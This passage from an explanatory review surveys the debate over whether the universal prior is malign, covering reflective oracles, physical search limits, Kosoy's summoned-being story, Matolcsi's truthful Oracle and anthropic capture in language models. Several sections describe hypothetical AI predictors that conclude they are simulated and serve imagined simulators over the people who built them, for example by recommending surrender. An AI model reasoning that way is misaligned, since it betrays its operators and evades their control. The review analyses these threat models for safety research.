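This makes the simulators' task harder than Christiano's story suggests. They have to know both the reference machine an inductor started from and how it approximates the prior, and no amount of data will make the choice of approximation irrelevant. Neth considers the reply that an agent might really hold the uncomputable prior and use computable approximations only to work out what it believes. He doubts that this is possible, since a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. If he is right, no physical agent uses the universal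 prior in the sense that the argument for malignity assumes.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and time limit. We therefore learn almost nothing about how a predictor behaves from knowing that it is such an approximation. The defender of the malignity argument can't infer that an inductor is open to manipulation just because it approximates a malign prior. For the same reason, nostalgebraist can't infer that every practical approximation will favor fast programs, unless he restricts "approximation" to procedures that someone would sensibly build.

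### Letting programs consult their own predictions

The defender suggested treating self-reference exactly with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined them for game theory, where players must predict opponents who are predicting them. The defender took Christiano's part in the paper as a sign that he had seen the problem with self-reference and wanted a better way to reason about it.

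A question to the oracle consists of a program $P$, which prints either a 0 or a 1, and a probability $p$. The oracle reports whether $P$ prints a 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random. A program can find the probability to any accuracy by asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about a thousandth.

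The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print a 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print a 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program print each bit half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that every reflective oracle must treat this program this way. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle gives consistent answers about all programs at once.

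A skeptical commenter thought this showed that simulators could achieve little. If a universe can see its own future by consulting a predictor that simulates it, its inhabitants can do the opposite of what they see. The commenter compared this to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveler prevents his own birth. A reflective oracle resolves the paradox by choosing randomly between the two outcomes. The commenter suspected that a civilization trying to send a message through the universal prior under these conditions would send only random noise.

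The reply was that noise is only one possible outcome. Suppose a civilization has $2^{100}$ possible actions but only two of them are consistent with everyone's predictions. Picking one of the $2^{100}$ actions takes 100 bits, but picking one of the two consistent actions takes only 1. Consistency therefore determines 99 bits, even if the oracle sets the last one at random.

The skeptic objected that an oracle can narrow down a prediction only to the extent that the event doesn't depend on the oracle's answer. The simulators' messages would depend on that answer, since otherwise the simulators wouldn't need the oracle. But ordinary games are counterexamples to the general claim, as the skeptic conceded. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each player's choice depends on what the others are expected to do, yet many games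 have only a few equilibria among a huge number of possible combinations of strategies.

Simulators also have little reason to behave like the contrary program, because they want the inductor to expect what they print. Suppose a program instead prints whichever bit is more likely according to the oracle. There are three consistent solutions: the program always prints a 1, always prints a 0, or prints each half the time. Nothing determines which solution the oracle adopts, which is another of the skeptic's worries. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

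How much this matters to simulators depends on what the open bit decides. If both consistent actions would serve their goals, they don't need to control the choice. If one would let them operate a city's dam and the other would do nothing, the 99 settled bits are of little use to them, because the oracle decides the one they care about. Rivalry makes noise more likely, because when one group wants to match a prediction and another wants to defeat it, the only stable solution may be a random one.

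### Predictors that belong to their own hypotheses

Later work has used such oracles to build versions of Solomonoff induction that can predict worlds containing the predictor itself. The ordinary version can't, because its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain a Solomonoff inductor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to construct a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe and also universes whose inhabitants predict with a universal prior over that same set.

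One weakness of the construction that uses reflective oracles is that the oracle makes arbitrary choices about programs that may never finish. If a program prints a 1 with probability 0.2, prints a 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.2 to 0.7. These choices affect the resulting prior, even though they have nothing to do with how simple a program is.

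For the other construction, Meulemans and colleagues introduce an oracle that answers questions only about the universal prior's predictions, and they leave out the probability that a program never finishes. This is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, but all agents that rely on the oracle have to share the same prior. Programs can also consult it only a limited number of times for each bit they print, so agents can't plan indefinitely far ahead. The resulting predictor exists and converges to correct predictions in every universe in the set, but it may not be unique, so fixing the weights might still leave its predictions undetermined.

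*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows what an inductor gains by being one of its own hypotheses. In one example, every second bit of the data repeats the bit before it, and someone chooses the other bits by looking at the inductor's predictions. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved that the ordinary universal prior can fail to learn this simple repetition rule. The prior's limit on total error doesn't help, because no program can compute the chosen bits, so none of the inductor's hypotheses is true.

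The reflective version does learn the rule. Its hypotheses have access to the inductor's own forecasts, so one of them copies those forecasts for the freely chosen bits and follows the rule for the rest. This hypothesis and the inductor have the same loss on the freely chosen bits, so their total losses can differ only because of the repeated bits, where the hypothesis is always right. The inductor's total loss can exceed that of any of its hypotheses by only a fixed number of bits, so its total loss on the repeated bits is bounded.

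Kusum extends the argument to rules that only restrict the next bit's probability to a range. If the rule's description length plus a fixed constant is 1,000 bits, the inductor's total expected squared error, measured from the permitted range, is at most about 347. Solomonoff's theorem gives the same bound for a 1,000-bit true hypothesis. Neither result limits when the errors occur.

### How much the oracles settle

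These constructions answer part of nostalgebraist's objection. He argued that no one had described a consistent situation in which programs contain people who use the prior that the programs belong to. Such situations have now been defined exactly and proved to exist. Simulators in a universe with access to the oracle could find out what an inductor would predict without running an endless series of copies of themselves, so the slowdown would not arise.

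But the prior in these constructions is not the universal prior of Christiano's argument, which is a sum over ordinary programs. Beings inside ordinary programs have no oracle. They might approximate one, since *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but they would still have only preliminary answers of unknown accuracy. The existence of a consistent ideal doesn't show that an approximation's errors stay small, which is what nostalgebraist and the defender disagreed about.

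The theorems also do not settle how much weight simulators would have in a reflective prior. Christiano told Wentworth that the problem might look identical with a reflective oracle in place of Solomonoff induction, and the later work does not rule this out. Even if an inductor can represent itself correctly, the relative weight of the simulators' hypothesis still depends on how long it is compared with the true one.

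One commenter thought nostalgebraist was basically right but would have called the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. Whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how the inductor gets access to it, what kind of approximation the inductor uses if it can only approximate the prior, and how much anyone would care about its decisions. The skeptic ended by asking for a formal model of simulators who try to send a message to an inductor. The skeptic offered to look at one if the defender had it in mind, but expected it to be hard to set up because the situation is so unrealistic.

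## Finite machines and human reasoners

Every inductor anyone could build has limited time, memory and energy, and so does every human. Several skeptics, and Christiano himself, therefore think malign simulators are unlikely to matter much in practice. Kosoy and others reply that simulators could influence a reasoner that never runs their program.

### How far a brute-force search could get

A commenter on Xu's post estimated that a physical inductor could try programs up to about 800 bits long. The commenter assumed that every atom in the universe checks one program per Planck time, about $5.4 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, until the universe runs out of usable energy in about $10^{110}$ years.

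The arithmetic holds up. There are about $3.2 \times 10^{117}$ seconds, or $5.9 \times 10^{160}$ Planck times, in $10^{110}$ years. With the usual estimate of $10^{80}$ atoms, the search can check about $6 \times 10^{240}$ programs, or about $2^{800}$. The commenter wrote the total as $10^{250}$, which is closer to $2^{830}$. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so the search ends at about 800 bits.

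That is 100 bytes, which is within Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with simulators, though far above his central estimate of 16. Hutter guesses that the real laws of physics take at least 16,000 bits, or 2,000 bytes. On these figures, a search from the shortest program to the longest would reach the simulators' program but never the true hypothesis, so the limit on length does not protect the inductor.

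The limit on running time is more helpful. The calculation gives each program a single step, and no universe produces life in one step. But the inductor could try fewer programs and run each for longer. If it stopped at 128 bits, Xu's central estimate, each program would get about $2^{672}$ steps, or $10^{202}$, which may be enough to produce a civilization, as far as anyone knows.

But no atom can compute that fast. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* gives a formula for the largest number of bits that a computer can process with energy $E$, in ergs, at temperature $T$, in kelvins:

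$$I_{\max} = 1.05 \times 10^{16}\,\frac{E}{T}$$

Converting $10^{80}$ hydrogen atoms entirely into energy would release about $1.5 \times 10^{77}$ ergs. At 2.7 kelvins, the present temperature of empty space, that is enough to process about $6 \times 10^{92}$ bits, or $2^{308}$. Waiting for the universe to cool helps only a little, since each tenfold drop in temperature adds about 3.3 to the exponent of 2.

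An inductor with this budget that stopped at 128 bits could spend about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$ operations on each program. The Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, so that is about 1,500 operations per electron. The program could not simulate the Earth's history exactly with so few operations, but it would still have to produce life, support a civilization and reproduce that history accurately enough to match a camera's data.

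These limits apply only to an inductor that tries every program. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time, so they can arrive at one that takes billions of bits to describe without trying the alternatives. A finite inductor can also be useful without much searching. One forum commenter gave the example of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up a few numbers to find a rule that continues them, and called it an abridged Solomonoff inductor. Nobody would expect to find simulators in it, because people chose the entries.

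Xu was not convinced that limits on time and memory solve the problem. They penalize every hypothesis, and he saw no reason for them to penalize simulators' universes more than others. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even very fast programs could be malign. One fast way to classify images is to search for a neural network that does it and then use that network. Finding the fastest possible network could make the search take longer, so the fastest program overall may use a slower network, which has time to pursue goals of its own.

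A commenter replied that real systems do have limits and that efficiency dominates everything in AI, so what an inductor would do without limits hardly matters. The commenter expected trouble from goal-directed processes inside trained systems, but not from aliens in the Game of Life. Hubinger's argument supports the commenter's worry better than it supports Christiano's, because a network can have its own goals without containing a universe.

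### Christiano's concession

In the discussion of Wentworth's review, Christiano largely agreed with the skeptics about the problem's practical importance, saying that the malignity of the universal prior is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". The problem arises when an inductor is much weaker than the agents among its hypotheses, and he thought designers should avoid that situation for other reasons.

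When Kosoy asked why, he answered that an inductor's designers want it to be as intelligent as their computing power allows. If it finds and runs a program much smarter than itself, they are using that power very badly. Suppose a laboratory spends 99% of its computing power on sorting through programs and 1% on running the best one, which contains brilliant simulators. The laboratory would do better to give the whole computer to the method of reasoning that makes the simulators so good. Merely deleting the simulators would make the inductor safer but even less intelligent, and a rival with a better method would overtake it.

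The concession applies to inductors that use their resources well, but not to a badly designed inductor with an enormous computer. Such an inductor would have little merit even apart from the concern about simulators.

Kosoy disputed that the inductor has to run the simulators. It could instead reason about what they would do, just as people draw conclusions about the center of the Sun without building a sun, and this need not be wasteful. Christiano accepted that this case is less pathological but still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because the inductor would be reasoning about how other agents reason when it could learn their lessons and apply them directly. A student who answers physics questions by imagining what a professor would say has the same problem.

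Wyeth also guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question is purely academic. One of his reasons is that people in Predictoria would have to reason about Adversaria, which is presumably hard and perhaps possible only approximately. How hard this reasoning is becomes the important question for real systems because, as Kosoy replied to Christiano, limiting how many programs a computer can run doesn't limit what it can infer.

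### The being who asks why it is itself

Kosoy thinks Solomonoff induction has misled people about where the danger comes from. Because it has unlimited computing power, the conclusion looks like a peculiarity of the universal prior. A real AI could not simulate other universes precisely, but it could still form beliefs about them. In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she says that three conditions are important:

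- The AI prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions.
- It can reason well enough about which civilizations arise in simple universes, and what they want. Kosoy calls this subject metacosmology.

Her story about wizards who summon a being to save their world shows how these conditions work together. The wizards' spell gives the being a strong desire to help whoever summoned it, and because of the world's laws, it wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid.

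The being finds an explanation in metacosmology. Many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate a world like this one from the being's point of view, so that it would conclude it was in such a simulation. The being decides that these simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want. In an alternative ending, it expects them to make the world break its apparent laws.

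The being never runs another universe, so the 800-bit limit doesn't protect the wizards. A speed prior may not protect them either, because Kosoy expects any powerful agent to prefer simple explanations in some form. She considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak to work out metacosmology, since that protection would disappear as the AI improved. The remaining option is to change what the hypotheses refer to, which is why she wants to remove bridge rules.

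Wyeth compares this reasoning to an argument for the existence of God. According to that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a conscious, thinking being when you could have been a rock, so perhaps a conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you should find out what He wants. Wyeth originally expected Solomonoff induction to reject this argument because including God makes the hypothesis more complicated. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people should, because it assigns a low probability to running inside a robot, which makes that fact surprising.

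Kosoy presents the story as informal and leaves a formal analysis for later. The story is a good argument that the universal prior is not essential to the danger, but it does not establish how far ahead the simulators would be for an AI that could only estimate what they want.

### An oracle that tells the truth

Matolcsi goes further and removes the universal prior from the argument. In his story, people in a dispute with neighboring aliens ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis. They ask for one probability if they go to war and another if they give in. The Oracle's only goal is to predict observations honestly.

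It reasons that a simulation of only an Oracle and its observations needs little computing power, so a civilization that wanted to influence important decisions could run millions of them for every real decision. With a million for each real decision, the Oracle's chance of facing the real one is about one in a million. The Oracle has never seen the simulators interfere, but they might be waiting until after it answers.

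The Oracle estimates that the simulators probably favor the aliens. If so, they will show a disapproving President to a simulated Oracle that recommends war and an approving one to an Oracle that recommends surrender. The Oracle therefore honestly predicts that surrender will win the President's approval.

The people affected have evidence that the Oracle lacks. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees this would be a valid point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer knows he has had a whole life, but the Oracle can't rule out that the simulators produced only his complaint.

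Matolcsi's argument does not depend on whether civilizations arise in very short programs, whether they can control easily described places, or whether anyone can compute the universal prior. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them. He concedes that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because a truthful Oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

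The forum user redbird welcomed the change because it had been hard to see how anyone could influence a fixed mathematical object such as the universal prior. But redbird found the remaining story implausible. In that story, a superintelligent adviser makes the elementary error of concluding that it is in a simulation. It then tries to win the approval of a President it considers simulated, and it assumes a great deal about what the simulators want.

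Matolcsi answered that the Oracle's belief is not an error, because most beings in its position really are in simulations. He added that the Oracle only reports what it expects to observe and isn't trying to win approval. Both answers follow from how he set up the story, and they don't show that a real civilization would run so many simulations.

redbird also doubted that short simulations are cheap if they have to be detailed, convincing and consistent, but didn't consider this doubt crucial. It may matter more than redbird thought. If convincing a superintelligence takes a million times as much computing power as Matolcsi supposes, the same resources pay for one simulation per real decision, and the Oracle's chance of being in the real case rises from one in a million to one half.

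Another commenter blamed the Oracle, because people wanted correct predictions about the real world but got a machine that performs well only in simulated ones. One reader proposed giving the Oracle the goal of answering its makers in the real universe accurately, so that it would ignore its performance in simulations. This would work if designers could specify that goal, but rewarding correct answers is not enough, because an Oracle whose goal concerns only the real world and one whose goal concerns whatever it will observe can give identical answers throughout training.

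Wyeth at first rejected the whole line of reasoning, for people and oracles as well as for Solomonoff induction. He thought the arguments were too informal and that intuitive estimates of description length easily go wrong. But he accepted Matolcsi's version as a correct generalization, and said the original was no stronger, since nobody had made its appeals to description length mathematically rigorous. He later replied that he had changed his mind and linked to his 2025 post, where he finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but keeps many of his doubts.

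### People as evidence

People prefer simple explanations and can think about simulators, yet almost none of them obey simulators. A commenter on Kosoy's review took this as a sign that her story depends on an unusual motivation. The summoned being wants to help whoever summoned it, in the abstract, whereas a person in its place would also become attached to the wizard who greeted them and to the goal of saving the world.

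The commenter expected that if a theory about other universes set these motives against one another, the concrete ones would win. They were confident that no argument from metacosmology could motivate them to stab their own family. Designers could build an AI that notices such conflicts and either looks for a plan that seems good in every way or stops and asks its supervisor.

Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators would send the whole family to hell if the stabbing didn't happen, and to heaven if it did. People already accept surgery and injections made from pathogens, which would look harmful to anyone who didn't know the reason for them. She also thought an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, while one that tolerated some conflict would let the malign hypotheses win.

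The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because some doubt would always remain about whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy called this doubt a symptom of not actually knowing metacosmology. People would take the theory more seriously if it explained something like the value of the fine-structure constant.

The commenter then asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology for long enough. If so, then on reflection she was on the simulators' side. If not, then a smart general reasoner can resist the argument, and an AI with humanlike priors might resist it too. The AI might also read her work and adopt her defense.

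Kosoy replied that the argument's force depends on who is considering it. Simulators have an obvious reason to target the summoned being but little reason to target a milkmaid. An argument that would convince an AI in a crucial position might therefore not convince a person.

She also suggested, tentatively, that people have learned to reason about the physical world without putting their own point of view at the center. This takes effort, which might explain why science developed so late and why people resisted the theory of evolution. An AI could learn to do the same, but it might do so by developing an internal reasoner with its own goals, and Kosoy thought this could replace one danger with another.

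Ordinary people's indifference to simulators is weak evidence for either side, because Kosoy and the commenter would both expect it from people who haven't worked out any metacosmology. People who accept the argument and still don't act on it provide stronger evidence.

Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a simulation but recommends that nobody change their life because of it. He says the idea felt real when he wrote about it at night in a silent office, and much less real the next morning under a blue sky. One reader wrote that they wouldn't expect to see anything supernatural even if they were much more historically important, and that Matolcsi's reasoning hadn't resolved their confusion about this. Another rejects almost any cosmology that implies they are a Boltzmann brain, a mind briefly assembled by random motion with false memories, because they treat such a strange conclusion as evidence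 against the theory that led to it.

Not everyone has this protection. Another reader reported intense psychological effects from similar reasoning, and suspected they were related to having practiced taking ideas seriously on an emotional level. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that people are protected by a loose connection between their abstract beliefs and their actions, rather than by a refutation of the argument. An AI would have that protection only if its training or design produced a similarly loose connection.

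One of Matolcsi's critics argued that training would teach AI systems to ignore reasoning about simulators. An agent that took such reasoning seriously would soon lose all its money to people who threatened to torture simulated copies of everyone on Earth. People don't give in to such threats, and the critic expected companies to train their AI systems to resist them too, because otherwise users could threaten a chatbot into producing racial slurs. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce an Oracle like his. Still, a system can learn to ignore threats from users without learning to ignore simulators when it predicts what will happen next.

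A commenter who debated Wyeth at length came to a similar view. The commenter had argued that any prior could be exploited if it gave some universes ten or a hundred times too much weight, because the inhabitants of those universes could offer the agent seemingly valuable rewards. But the commenter concluded that a real superintelligence wouldn't be a simple reasoner with a fixed prior. Early ones would rely on something like common sense, and later ones would formalize their reasoning only after thinking through these problems. This is a forecast about how AI will develop, and it depends on no early system being both powerful and rigid.

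Xu uses human reasoning as evidence about the simulators, in an argument similar to nostalgebraist's appeal to symmetry. If people refuse to use the prior because it is malign, beings in other universes may do the same, which would leave simulators with nobody to influence. Xu's example of an exception is a universe with so much computing power that people start basing decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers it.

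### Predictors trained on data

Steiner dismissed the problem for neural networks, arguing that they don't account for things they can't simulate. But according to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument for malignity to the implicit prior of neural networks and concludes that they are also likely to generalize catastrophically.

The year before Matolcsi's post, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) described a similar danger for large language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat such a model as predicting what a set of "cameras" will record, where the cameras stand for the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. They use the term "anthropic capture" for the case where the model comes to treat its data as the output of a simulation. It might then predict that the simulation's operators will suddenly alter the world, and those operators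 could make it predict almost anything.

This could happen because the model considers simulations likely from the start, or because a user asks it to assume something improbable. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a simulation whose operators would certainly stage a particular coincidence. If the coincidence has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening naturally and the user tells the model that it happened, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of the simulation.

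Hubinger and colleagues think the danger depends on how the model represents its cameras. A model that represents the right physical process would never predict what simulated cameras will show, because those are different cameras. A model that allows for every process that could have generated its data, as Solomonoff induction does, would include simulations. Kosoy has a similar concern about hypotheses that refer directly to an AI's observations.

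Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model won't use any of its capacity on simulations, since keeping track of them doesn't improve its performance in training. But if training produces a general method of searching for explanations, simulations would be among the explanations the model considers. The model might consider simulations but refuse on principle to give in to blackmail from whoever runs them, though that would make it more like an agent and less like a pure predictor. Better prompts are unlikely to help, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that confidence would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

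Sterkenburg cites six examples of work from 2024 and 2025 on deep learning and Solomonoff induction. If trained networks prefer simple explanations in a similar way to Solomonoff induction, they meet one of Kosoy's conditions. Anthropic capture also requires them to treat simulated cameras as a possible source of their data, and a preference for simple explanations would not show that they do.

### If the original argument fails

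Someone who refutes Christiano's argument has not necessarily refuted Matolcsi's. Even if the true hypothesis were proved to be 1,000 bits shorter than any simulators' hypothesis, Matolcsi's Oracle could still believe that it was in a simulation, because it counts simulations instead of comparing program lengths. Cohen's doubts about output channels don't apply to the Oracle, since its simulators supply its observations directly. The objection from nostalgebraist that nobody can compute the prior doesn't apply either.

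Objections about motives do apply to both Christiano's and Matolcsi's arguments, since each needs simulators who care about other universes and whose aims favor one decision over another. Producing accurate data is difficult in both cases, but Matolcsi's simulators have an easier task because they have to convince an Oracle, while Christiano's have to match an inductor's data almost bit for bit.

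The general argument also has weaknesses that the original lacks. It requires an AI that counts simulated copies when estimating where it is, and people who act on the AI's raw probabilities. People could instead ask which decision is best when weighted by its importance, as Matolcsi recommends. This solution is harder to apply to Kosoy's version, because the summoned being acts on its own conclusions.

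Part of the problem would remain even if no other universe existed. One of Matolcsi's readers pointed out that a prediction market, where people bet on future events, has a similar weakness when officials use its prices to make decisions. Traders with more money have more influence on the price, and some may care about the decision itself. A trader who stands to gain $10 million if a city builds a bridge can afford to lose $1 million on bets that make the bridge look like a good idea. The reader wondered whether larger rewards for accuracy would prevent this, but couldn't say how to design them.
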